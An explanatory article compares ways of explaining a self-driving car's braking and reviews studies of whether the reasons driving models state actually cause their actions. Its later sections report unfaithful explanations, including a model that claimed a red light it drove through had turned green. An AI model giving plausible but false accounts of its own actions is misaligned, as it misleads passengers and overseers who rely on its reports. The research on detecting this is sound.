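An invented scene makes the methods easier to compare. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a wet road. A pedestrian is starting to step out from behind a parked van that hides the kerb. A camera on the car's front corner detects her shoulder, but the passenger can see only the van. The car brakes at 6 metres per second every second (m/s²), and the passenger asks why.

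### Where a reason could be found

A modular system splits driving into stages. Perception software turns camera images into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 15 metres ahead, 80 per cent certain". Prediction software estimates where each object may go next. Planning software compares possible manoeuvres, and a controller turns the best one into steering and braking.

Engineers decide what each stage passes to the next, so they can read part of the reason for a decision in each stage's output. In the scene, the car's log might show a pedestrian, a 60 per cent chance that she would cross, and a better score for stopping than for driving on. The log would not show why the perception software classified a few pixels beside a van as a pedestrian, because that stage is usually a neural network.

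An end-to-end system uses jointly trained neural networks to turn sensor data directly into the car's motion. The industry is increasingly adopting this design, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA about its driving model of the same name. The design lets engineers train the whole system at once, but it removes the hand-built interfaces between stages, where reasons were easiest to read. Engineers are left with the images, the path and a very large number of internal values. They can analyse these or train the network to write text as well.

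### Heatmaps

A gradient heatmap shows which pixels the braking is most sensitive to. It needs a camera image and access to the trained network. If b is the braking that the network produces and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the heat at that pixel is

|∂b/∂xᵢ|,

the rate at which the braking would change if the pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Backpropagation, the procedure that engineers also use to train networks, gives this rate for every pixel in one backward pass. The result is a copy of the image with the most influential pixels shaded.

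In the scene, the shading would probably fall around the van's front edge. An engineer could not tell from this whether the network had responded to the pedestrian's shoulder, the van or the contrast between them.

A gradient can also miss an important cause. Suppose the braking b depends on p, the network's internal estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is there, and that b = 12p up to a maximum of 6 m/s². At p = 0.9 the braking has already reached its maximum, so a small change in p doesn't change the braking and the gradient is zero. The high estimate would therefore remove the pedestrian from the heatmap, even though she caused the braking. A variant called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. If p rises from 0 to 0.9 along the way, the braking grows until p reaches 0.5, and the sum is 12 × 0.5 = 6 m/s²,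 the full amount.

Attention heatmaps use something the network calculates anyway. Many networks contain attention layers, which divide an image into patches and give each patch j a score sⱼ. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

An attention layer outputs the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information from patch j and αⱼ is that patch's weight. The heatmap shades each patch according to its weight.

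A large weight does not guarantee a large effect. Suppose the van's patch has a weight of 0.6, the pedestrian's 0.3 and the rest of the image 0.1. For simplicity, let each v be an amount of braking in m/s²: 1 for the van, 18 for the pedestrian and 0 for the rest. The van then contributes 0.6 m/s² and the pedestrian 5.4 m/s². The heatmap would shade the van twice as strongly as the pedestrian, although the pedestrian accounts for 90% of the braking.

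Attention heatmaps can also be coarse. Alpamayo-R1 turns a 448-by-280-pixel camera image into 160 units of information, so a map of the attention to them would have only 16 by 10 cells. The pedestrian's shoulder might share a cell with the van.

Heatmaps are useful to engineers who are looking for faults, such as a network that brakes for shadows, and can compare thousands of images. A passenger who sees a van highlighted on a heatmap still doesn't know why the car braked.

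### Shapley values

Shapley values divide an outcome among the factors that contributed to it. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised them in 1953 as a fair way to share what a group of players earns by cooperating. An engineer who wants to apply them to braking lists some factors and runs the driving model with every combination of them. Here the factors are the pedestrian and the wet road:

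| Factors present | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 4 |
| Wet road only | 0 |
| Both | 6 |

The engineer then adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much braking each one adds.

| Order | Added by the pedestrian | Added by the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian first | 4 | 2 |
| Wet road first | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 1 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The pedestrian gets 5 m/s² and the wet road 1, which add up to the 6 m/s² that the passenger felt. For a set N of n factors, the value of factor i is

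φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors and v(S) is the braking when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

The wet road adds 2 m/s² of braking, but only when the other factor is also present. The method splits this extra braking equally between the two factors, so the wet road gets a value of 1. Such values are easy to misread because they may not match what would happen if one factor changed. The car would not brake at all on an empty wet road, and drying the road here would reduce the braking by 2 m/s², from 6 to 4.

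The engineer also has to decide what it means for a factor to be absent. She can paint a grey patch over the pedestrian, but the network may mistake the patch for an obstacle. If she fills in an empty pavement instead, she has to guess what the van was hiding. The number of runs also doubles with each added factor, because n factors have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten factors need 1,024 runs and twenty need more than a million, so engineers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

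### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the scene that would have changed the car's action. If x is the scene, f(x) the action and d a measure of how different two scenes are, the task is to find the scene x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The computer tries altered versions of a scene until it finds the one closest to the original in which the car acts differently. It only needs to run the network many times, not look inside it.

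The reason depends on whether the question is why the car braked at all or why it braked so hard, but Shapley values give the same answer to both. In the table above, the car would not have braked without the pedestrian, so the pedestrian is the reason it braked. On a dry road it would have braked at 4 m/s² instead of 6, so the wet road is one reason it braked so hard.

A counterfactual can be made more precise by moving the pedestrian instead of removing her. Suppose the car brakes for anyone within 1.5 metres of its lane and she is 0.9 metres away. The car would have driven on if she had been just over 0.6 metres further from the lane. An engineer can compare that figure with the distance the car is supposed to allow, and an investigator can check it against a recording.

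The difficulty is choosing d. Moving the van two metres might also have changed the action, by giving the camera a full view of a pedestrian who turned out to be standing still. It is not obvious whether moving the van two metres is a bigger change than moving the pedestrian 0.6 metres. If d counts differences between pixels, the smallest change may be scattered specks that nobody would notice but that alter the network's output. Such a change exposes a weakness in the network, but it would mean nothing to a passenger. Researchers therefore usually restrict the search to changes that could happen on a road.

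### Simulating what else could have happened

Moving one person in a picture leaves out how everyone else would have reacted. If the pedestrian had waited, the cyclist behind the car might have overtaken. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh try to capture this by simulating how the whole scene could have unfolded. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA that explains a manoeuvre in three steps:

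1. It takes the recorded traffic back to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. It simulates what happens next many times (100 in most of the experiments), with the other road users behaving differently from one simulation to the next.
3. It checks which simulations contain the same manoeuvre and what else happens in them.

The results for the crossing scene might look like this. The figures are invented, and each pair of rows covers the same 100 simulations.

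| What happens | Simulations | Car slows |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian keeps walking | 50 | 46 |
| Pedestrian waits | 50 | 6 |
| Cyclist stays close behind | 50 | 27 |
| Cyclist drops back | 50 | 25 |

The car slows in 92 per cent of the simulations in which the pedestrian walks and in 12 per cent of those in which she waits, a difference of 80 percentage points. For the cyclist, the difference is only 4 points, so the car slowed mainly because the pedestrian was walking. CEMA compares many features at once by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts from yes-or-no features whether the car makes the manoeuvre. It then ranks the features by their weights.

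That answer describes an event, but CEMA can also identify a purpose by comparing the average results of the simulations with and without the manoeuvre. Suppose slowing adds four seconds to the trip, and a collision occurs in none of the 52 simulations where the car slows but in 3 of the 48 where it doesn't. If the planner gives collisions enough weight, the explanation is that the car slowed to avoid one.

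This comparison can understate the danger. Three of the 48 simulations ended in a collision, about 6 per cent, but in 44 of them the pedestrian waited, so driving on was safe. In the other four she walked and the car kept going, and three of those ended in a collision. Gyevnar and colleagues model the comparison on a randomised trial, which would assign the car's action at random, but here the car chooses its action partly in response to what other road users do.

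A passenger can combine the two kinds of answer by asking follow-up questions. In one of the paper's simulated conversations, a passenger asks why the car is going to change lanes and learns that it will reach its destination sooner. She asks why, and the answer is that the vehicle ahead will be slower. She asks why again and learns that the vehicle ahead is going to brake and turn right. A grammar program wrote the answers, but the researchers translated the questions into computer code by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a car could understand a passenger's own words.

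CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four simulated driving scenarios. In one, the researchers raised the number of vehicles to 20, most of which had no effect on the car, and CEMA still found the same main causes. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor. But the simulated car could observe all the other vehicles, so these tests reveal little about how CEMA would handle someone hidden by a van.

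*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tests a later method, AXIS, on ten scenarios, three of which do include hidden vehicles. In one, a building blocks the car's view to the left. The car detects a vehicle on the main road rolling to a stop, infers that it is giving way to something out of sight, and gives way too.

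In AXIS, a language model chooses which simulations to run. It can remove a vehicle, add one, or make a vehicle turn at a given moment. In each of up to ten rounds, the model receives a description of the result in words and numbers, drafts an explanation and chooses what to try next.

At the crossing, the language model might first remove the pedestrian and then the van. If the car still slowed without the pedestrian but drove on once the van no longer hid the kerb, the hidden kerb would have been enough to make it slow. The passenger would learn that the car slows for places where someone might be, which would help her predict what it will do at the next parked van.

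AXIS scored better than the same language models working from a description of the scene without a simulator. On a five-point scale for correctness, the average rose from 3.00 to 3.23 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a difference within the margin of error, and from 3.59 to 4.23 with its o4-mini. The comparison favored AXIS, because the researchers used the scores themselves to pick its best explanation from all the rounds and counted that one. Another language model scored each explanation by comparing it with one written by experts. It tended to mark explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might consider superfluous.

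### Planners that people can read

CEMA and AXIS work out a planner's reasons by running it again under different conditions. If engineers design the planner to be readable, they can instead take the reason from the calculation that produced the decision. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) does this with a planner called IGP2, which the CEMA experiments also used.

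IGP2 chooses among a few named actions, such as continuing, changing lanes and stopping. It first estimates where other road users are probably heading. It then runs a tree search, a set of short simulations that branch wherever the car has a choice, and scores each one for things like journey time, comfort and collisions. An explanation system called XAVI keeps a record of the search. It calculates the probability of choosing action ω in situation s as

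p(ω | s) = N(s, ω) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the search made a choice in that situation and N(s, ω) is the number of times it chose ω. XAVI combines these probabilities with the scores in a Bayesian network, a model of how some quantities depend on others.

Suppose the search at the crossing runs 40 simulations, trying stopping in 28 and continuing in 12. The probability of continuing is then 12/40 = 0.3, which measures how often the search tried continuing, not how unsure the car was. In five of the 12 simulations where the car continues, it hits the pedestrian because she walks out. XAVI puts results like these into a fixed sentence pattern that names an alternative action, its effects and their causes. The passenger might hear: "If we had continued, we might have hit a pedestrian, because she was probably about to cross."

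XAVI can only give reasons that its planner, IGP2, can represent. IGP2 has actions for stopping and giving way but none for slowing slightly because a kerb is out of sight, so XAVI could not give that as a reason. Its explanations also cover only the planning that follows perception. If the camera software mistook a bin for a pedestrian, XAVI would correctly report that the planner stopped for a pedestrian, but the passenger would still get a false account of the road. The only published tests of XAVI are preliminary and were all done in simulation.

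Another approach is to keep the unreadable model and train a decision tree to imitate it. Omeiza and colleagues have built such a system, which turns the tree's branches into sentences. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model that drives the vehicle. It may brake for a pedestrian in the same situations as the original model, but for different reasons.

### Sentences learned from people

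Developers can also train a network to write the explanation. The early systems learned from BDD-X, a collection of driving videos from 2018 with explanations written by people. During training, the network receives a video and adjusts its weights to make the human explanation more probable, one word at a time. It minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, video),

where wₜ is the t-th word of the explanation. A new video goes in, and a sentence comes out.

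At the crossing, such a network might write that the car is slowing because someone is about to cross. That would be helpful if it were true, but the formula rewards the network for using the words a person would have chosen and includes nothing about the calculation that produced the braking. People who explain a video are also guessing at the driver's reasons from what they can see. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues object that these text generators are surrogates that are neither causal nor transparent.

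In visual question answering, the network receives images and a question, such as "Is anyone behind the van?", and writes an answer. This gives the user more control than a heatmap does, because they can ask about several possible reasons in turn. However, many training datasets deal with traffic signs, rights of way or the movements of other vehicles, and do not link the answers to what the car itself did. A correct answer about a pedestrian shows that the network can recognise her in the image, but not that the car braked for her.

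The model that answers the questions doesn't have to be able to drive. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an August 2026 page about the Alpamayo models, reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on a test of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, while NVIDIA's newest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433.

Some developers separate the driving from the explaining. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained networks to control a simulated car's speed and added three language-model modules. The first translates the passenger's spoken request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop". The second compares the request with what the car is doing, and the third writes an explanation if they conflict.

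The driving network takes eight numbers as input, including the car's speed, the state of the next traffic light and the distance to the nearest pedestrian who is crossing. If the passenger had asked for a fast ride and the car slowed for a pedestrian, the explaining module could mention the pedestrian. It would infer the pedestrian's importance from the situation and the car's action, without access to the network's calculations. The design limits explanations to moments when the passenger is likely to want one, but the researchers tested it only in simulation, on a road with one lane in each direction.

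### Models that write a reason and a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both language and driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists four kinds of output: descriptions in words, numerical paths, control signals, and short commands such as "change lanes".

*DriveVer* (2026) distinguishes two families of language-based driving models. Models such as Senna give short commands to a separate planner, so an engineer can read each command. Models such as Waymo's EMMA produce the path themselves, and many write out intermediate reasoning first.

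Alpamayo-R1 belongs to the second family. Its inputs are images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, instructions in text. It writes a short reasoning trace and then a path of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second. Each part of the sequence can depend on everything before it, which gives

p(reason, path | inputs) = p(reason | inputs) × p(path | inputs, reason).

NVIDIA found that the traces in earlier training data were often too vague to explain a decision. Some merely advised the car to be cautious, or mentioned sunny weather that had no bearing on what it did. Others cited events that happened only later in the video, after the decision. NVIDIA therefore built a new dataset by a stricter procedure, which could work like this at the crossing:

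- The labeller, a person or a program, finds the moment just before the car starts to brake and uses only what the cameras had recorded by then. If the pedestrian's face appears a second later, the explanation cannot mention it.
- The labeller picks a decision from a fixed list. "Yield" fits better than "speed adaptation", which covers features of the road such as bends and speed bumps.
- The labeller notes only the things that influenced the decision, here a partly hidden pedestrian who may be about to cross, and marks her movement as highly uncertain.
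- These notes become a sentence, such as "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van."

The procedure rules out some bad explanations, but the labeller still has to infer why the recorded driver braked. After training the model on these examples, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the reasoning traces and their agreement with the path. A larger AI model judged the quality of the reasoning. By NVIDIA's measures, this stage improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and agreement with the path by 37 per cent.

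The complete model also planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation. This suggests that learning to write reasons can improve driving, but it doesn't establish that the sentence on the screen caused the braking, because the path in the formula above depends on the inputs as well as the reason. A network could learn to brake directly from the image of the shoulder and write the sentence separately. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the directions two Alpamayo models stated hardly predicted which way their paths went, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserting contradictory reasons barely changed the paths of the models it tested.

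### Which systems run in vehicles

Writing out reasons takes time, and delay matters more in a car than in a chat window. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds from input to output during road tests in a city. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in that time. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also aim for speed with *Reasoning-VLA*, which generates the whole path in parallel, but they evaluated it on benchmarks. According to Braoui and colleagues, the language-based systems SimLingo and X-Driver were validated only in simulation, where they had trouble keeping up in real time.

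Sources conflict on whether Alpamayo has reached customers. In January 2026 Electrek reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car to ship with Alpamayo's reasoning. NVIDIA describes the CLA's software as Level 2 driver assistance. On a page from August, NVIDIA states that the published Alpamayo models are meant for data centres and that the first production vehicles with smaller versions should arrive around late 2026 or early 2027. The August page is probably the better guide, since the company has little reason to play down its own product.

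Engineers make smaller versions of a reasoning model by distillation, in which a compact "student" network learns to imitate the large one. A student that learned only the large model's driving paths would not write reasons, so a car could run a distilled reasoning model and still be unable to explain its decisions to a passenger.

The table compares the methods. Computing times are comparable only if the methods run on similar hardware, and a published time was available only for Alpamayo-R1.

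| Method | Question it answers | Intended user | Computing needed | Must the driving model be built for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | Which pixels affect the braking most if they change slightly? | Engineers | One backward pass per image; more for integrated gradients | No, but it needs access to the network's internal values |
| Attention heatmap | Which parts of the image get the most weight? | Engineers | Almost none beyond the driving itself | It must have attention layers |
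| Shapley values | How much of the braking belongs to each factor? | Engineers and investigators | 2ⁿ runs for n factors, or a sample of them | No |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have changed the action? | Engineers, investigators and passengers | Many runs of the model | No |
| CEMA | Which events and goals account for the manoeuvre? | Passengers | 100 simulations per question in most experiments | No, but it needs a simulator that can predict the car's behaviour |
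| AXIS | What would have happened if others had acted differently? | Passengers | Up to 10 rounds of simulation and writing | No, but it needs a simulator that can run the car's driving software |
| XAVI | Why this action and not another? | Passengers | Reuses the planner's own search | Yes |
| Text generator trained on human explanations | What reason would a person give? | Passengers | One run of the text generator | No |
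| Visual question answering | Whatever the user asks about the scene | Engineers and passengers | One run per question | No |
| Separate language models (Braoui and colleagues) | Why is the car not doing what I asked? | Passengers | Extra language-model runs for requests, checks and explanations | No, but they need to know the situation and the action |
| Vision-language-action model | What reason does the model write along with its path? | Engineers, and possibly passengers | 99 milliseconds in total for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests | Yes |

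## Do the explanations report the real cause of the action?

A stated reason is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reports what caused the car to act. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a red light behind a lorry, and the screen shows "Stopping for the red light." The passenger can see the light, so she believes the explanation. But the network may have learned from its training videos to stop when the vehicle ahead shows its brake lights, and the red light may have had no effect. In that case the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it leads her to expect the car to stop at the next red light even if there is no lorry in front.

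She cannot find this out by checking the sentence against the road, because the light really is red. Comparing the sentence with one a human wrote for the same video wouldn't reveal it either. Researchers have to change something and see what happens to the explanation or to the car's path.

### How to test a stated reason

The simplest test of a heatmap is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time, and make the heatmap for the same image again. This erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that still looks the same cannot be showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the test, using ordinary image classifiers. Plain gradients passed, but some popular refinements of them produced nearly the same picture with random weights, much as a program that traces the edges of objects would.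 A heatmap that passes may still mislead, because the test only rules out heatmaps that ignore the training.

The engineer uses a counterfactual, as in the previous section, to test whether an object caused an action. She erases the pedestrian at the crossing and the pedestrian's shadow from every camera image, then checks whether the car still brakes. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reproduces an example in which erasing a pedestrian changed a model's decision from "stop" to "go".

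If a model writes its reason before its path, an engineer can run another test, which comes from research on language models. She changes "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian" to "Keep going, the crossing is clear", keeps the images the same, and has the model calculate a path from the altered text. Because a network may react to any new wording, she also tries a paraphrase of the original reason. If the contradictory reason moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

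Erasing the pedestrian shows whether she caused the braking, while rewriting the sentence shows whether the model used it to calculate the path. The two results can differ. The model may correctly write that the car is braking for a pedestrian without using that sentence to calculate the path. It may also write about a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car may brake because of what it wrote.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs that produce the explanation and the vehicle's path from the same visual information. In these designs the path does not depend on the explanation, so the explanation cannot be a step in choosing the path.

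### When either of two causes would have been enough

A car's explanation that it stopped for a pedestrian may be true even if the car still stops after an engineer erases the pedestrian from its input. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the signal is red. Two models stop, and both write that they are stopping for the pedestrian. Model A stops for pedestrians and for red lights, while model B stops only for red lights. With the pedestrian erased, both models would still stop for the red light, but only model A's explanation could be true.

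| Scene | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | Stops | Stops |
| Red light, pedestrian erased | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian, light changed to green | Stops | Drives on |
| Green light, pedestrian erased | Drives on | Drives on |

Erasing the pedestrian gives the same result for both models, although she had no influence on model B. Only changing the light to green gives different results.

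This affects how researchers define a cause. In *CausalDriveBench*, an object is an active cause if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Taken literally, this definition means that neither the pedestrian nor the light is an active cause of model A's stop, because the car would still stop if only one of them were removed. To avoid this, testers have to remove objects together as well as separately.

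The same problem arises with text. If the images are enough to make the car brake, it will still brake when the sentence is deleted, even if the sentence alone would also have made it brake. Replacing the sentence with one that contradicts the images is a harder test. But a passenger would want the car to brake even if its text were a false sentence such as "the crossing is clear." A car that depends little on its own text may therefore be safer, though its text is a worse guide to why it acted.

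### What happened when researchers changed the reasons

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from KAIST in South Korea, applied both kinds of test to four driving models, using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the camera input.

The table gives the average distance in metres between each model's original path and its new one. The researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the figures for text.

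| Model | Scenes in dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 799 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 799 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 349 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 349 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 349 | Less than 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on its meaning. Replacing the reason with meaningless filler affected them more than rewriting the decision did, and rewriting the decision affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but rewriting the decision moved its path less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

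The KAIST researchers describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but comparing the effect with that of losing all the cameras makes Alpamayo-1.5 look less responsive than it is, since few changes could affect a car more. Rewriting the decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres on average, which could decide whether the car stops before a crossing or on it.

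They also checked whether each model's path went in the direction its unedited text stated. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes in the larger dataset and 66 of 74 in the smaller one. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than a coin toss. The low rates for the Alpamayo models may be partly because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right can end up to the right of where it started.

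AutoVLA's results show why a match between explanation and action is weak evidence that the explanation caused the action. The model's planned path nearly always matched its text, yet rewriting the text changed the path fairly little. Something else probably determined both, such as the driving instruction the model also receives. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using the text.

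For the object-removal test, the researchers erased the object that the model's reason had cited in each of 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. None of the new reasons cited the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. However, the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

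The KAIST results are a better guide than the test of contradictory reasons in *CausalDriveBench*, because that test used only one scene. The contradictory reasons barely changed the paths, which suggested an even weaker link between reasons and paths.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* asks models 7,285 questions about what caused a car's behaviour and what would have changed it. The best of the 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, though this may understate its ability because answers the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong. Models that answered better did not plan noticeably better paths (the correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1). However, 13 models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship, and comparing models cannot show whether any one model's reasons are true.

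### Answers without a view of the road

A model can also write a convincing answer about a road it cannot see. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) put driving questions to 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in words. The study repeated the questions with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or camera failure, and then with completely black images.

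The table shows the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33 per cent.

| | Normal images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion weights) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion weights) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

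GPT-4o did just as well without images. The questions named the camera and gave the road user's position in the picture, which may have been enough for a good guess. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL did much worse without images, so some models were using the images. All four models had similar scores with normal images, so those scores did not show this difference.

Open-ended answers to normal and black images were harder to tell apart. When GPT-4o was asked to suggest what the car should do next, another language model scored its answers at 75.8 out of 100 with normal images and 73.2 with black ones. General advice to keep a safe distance suits most roads, so a high score for it is poor evidence that the model used the image.

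Some models wrote that they couldn't tell how an object was moving, but usually only when the question mentioned the damage to the image. Mentioning the damage lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. The lower accuracy may be an improvement if the correct answers it gave without the mention were lucky guesses.

These models answered questions but did not drive, and newer models have since replaced them. The results are most useful as a warning that an explanation may score highly without depending on the images if the evaluation never removes them.

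### Misleading questions

The wording of a question can also mislead a model when the images are clear. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, chose five scenes from videos of real driving and asked LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images, two questions about each. One question described the car's action correctly, and the other was misleading. In one scene, the car was driving straight at a green light, past a sign that banned right turns, and the misleading question was about a right turn. In all five scenes, LLaVA failed to correct the mistake in the misleading question.

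Twenty people then judged the answers, giving 100 judgments for each type of question. They rated answers to the ordinary questions correct 78 times, incorrect 9 times and uncertain 13 times. They rated answers to the misleading questions incorrect 97 times and uncertain 3 times.

The participants had an advantage because the researchers told them what the car was really doing. A passenger who feels the car going straight could also reject an explanation of a right turn. But she would find it much harder to reject a false reason for something the car did do, as with the robotaxi behind the lorry.

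LLaVA wasn't driving the car, so it had no access to the cause of any action. The 78 favourable judgments show only that people found its answers plausible. Because the experiment used five scenes picked by the researchers, it shows that misleading questions can work, but not how often they would in normal use.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a similar experiment with six video clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, and a related model called Video-LLaVA. The model correctly answered ordinary questions about three of the clips. When the researchers asked misleading questions about two others, it mentioned a red light in a scene with no traffic lights and said that a car turning right was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic.

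In the last clip, the car drove through a red light, and the model explained that the light had turned green. This is the most dangerous of these errors, because it hides a driving mistake from someone who might have reported it or ended the ride.

### Training the reason and the action to agree

Training that rewarded a model when its reason matched its path improved agreement by NVIDIA's measure, but the KAIST test showed no sign that cars went in the stated direction more often. Alpamayo-1.5, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 46 per cent of scenes, compared with 49 per cent for the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not been trained that way. NVIDIA's measure may have captured other kinds of agreement, such as whether the car slowed down as its text described.

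Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to check five things:

- The description of the scene matches the image.
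- The justification follows from the description.
- The chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
- The path also fits the justification.

If each check R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the overall result is

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so one failure makes the whole explanation fail. The researchers rewarded a driving model for passing Pinocchio's checks as well as for planning accurate paths. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes in Germany, having trained it on scenes from the United States. Before reinforcement learning, 28 per cent of its explanations passed all five checks. Rewarding accurate paths alone raised this to 43 per cent, and adding Pinocchio raised it to 61 per cent. In return, the average path error was about 4 per cent larger than with the reward for accurate paths alone.

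Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and graded the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. Those biases probably don't explain all of it, because Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human judges in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check.

The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio gave both a suitable reason and a suitable path in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of about two scenes, five compared with three. Both models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten, although neither had trained on AI-generated images.

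Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can pass every check without being faithful, because the path may still come directly from the images. Training for agreement could even make unfaithful explanations harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions that now reveal some of them. A developer who trains for agreement should therefore repeat the tests afterwards, by rewriting the reason and removing the object it cites.

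Their strict definition of faithfulness is also too demanding for a car. It requires the written steps to contain all the information about the scene that the car uses to plan its path. An instruction to yield doesn't include the distance to the crossing, so a car that planned from it alone couldn't determine where to stop. A more realistic requirement is that the stated reason affects the path in the way a reader would expect.

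### Should the driving model be readable instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining unreadable models is the wrong goal when mistakes can ruin lives. She points out that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even an explanation that predicts the model's decisions well may use different information than the model does.

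Rudin recommends models that people can read from the start. She disputes that they must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and criminal record. For images, she points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples.

The usual reply is that a car's perception is too complex for a system whose reasoning people can read, at least for now. A single 448-by-280-pixel colour image contains 376,320 numbers, and no single number identifies a pedestrian. Nobody has written a short set of rules that reliably recognises a person's shoulder behind a parked van in the rain. Comparing parts of a picture with stored examples works for identifying a bird in a photograph, but a car has to follow many moving and partly hidden objects at once. Readability would do little to make up for missing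 a pedestrian whom an unreadable system would have detected.

This reply is stronger for perception than for planning. Once software has turned the images into a list of objects, the planner works with distances, speeds and rights of way, the kind of meaningful quantities Rudin has in mind. A readable planner such as IGP2 can accurately explain its own choice, but only in terms of what the list contains. If the pedestrian is looking at her phone and the list records only her position and speed, the planner cannot take the phone into account, whereas an end-to-end model might.

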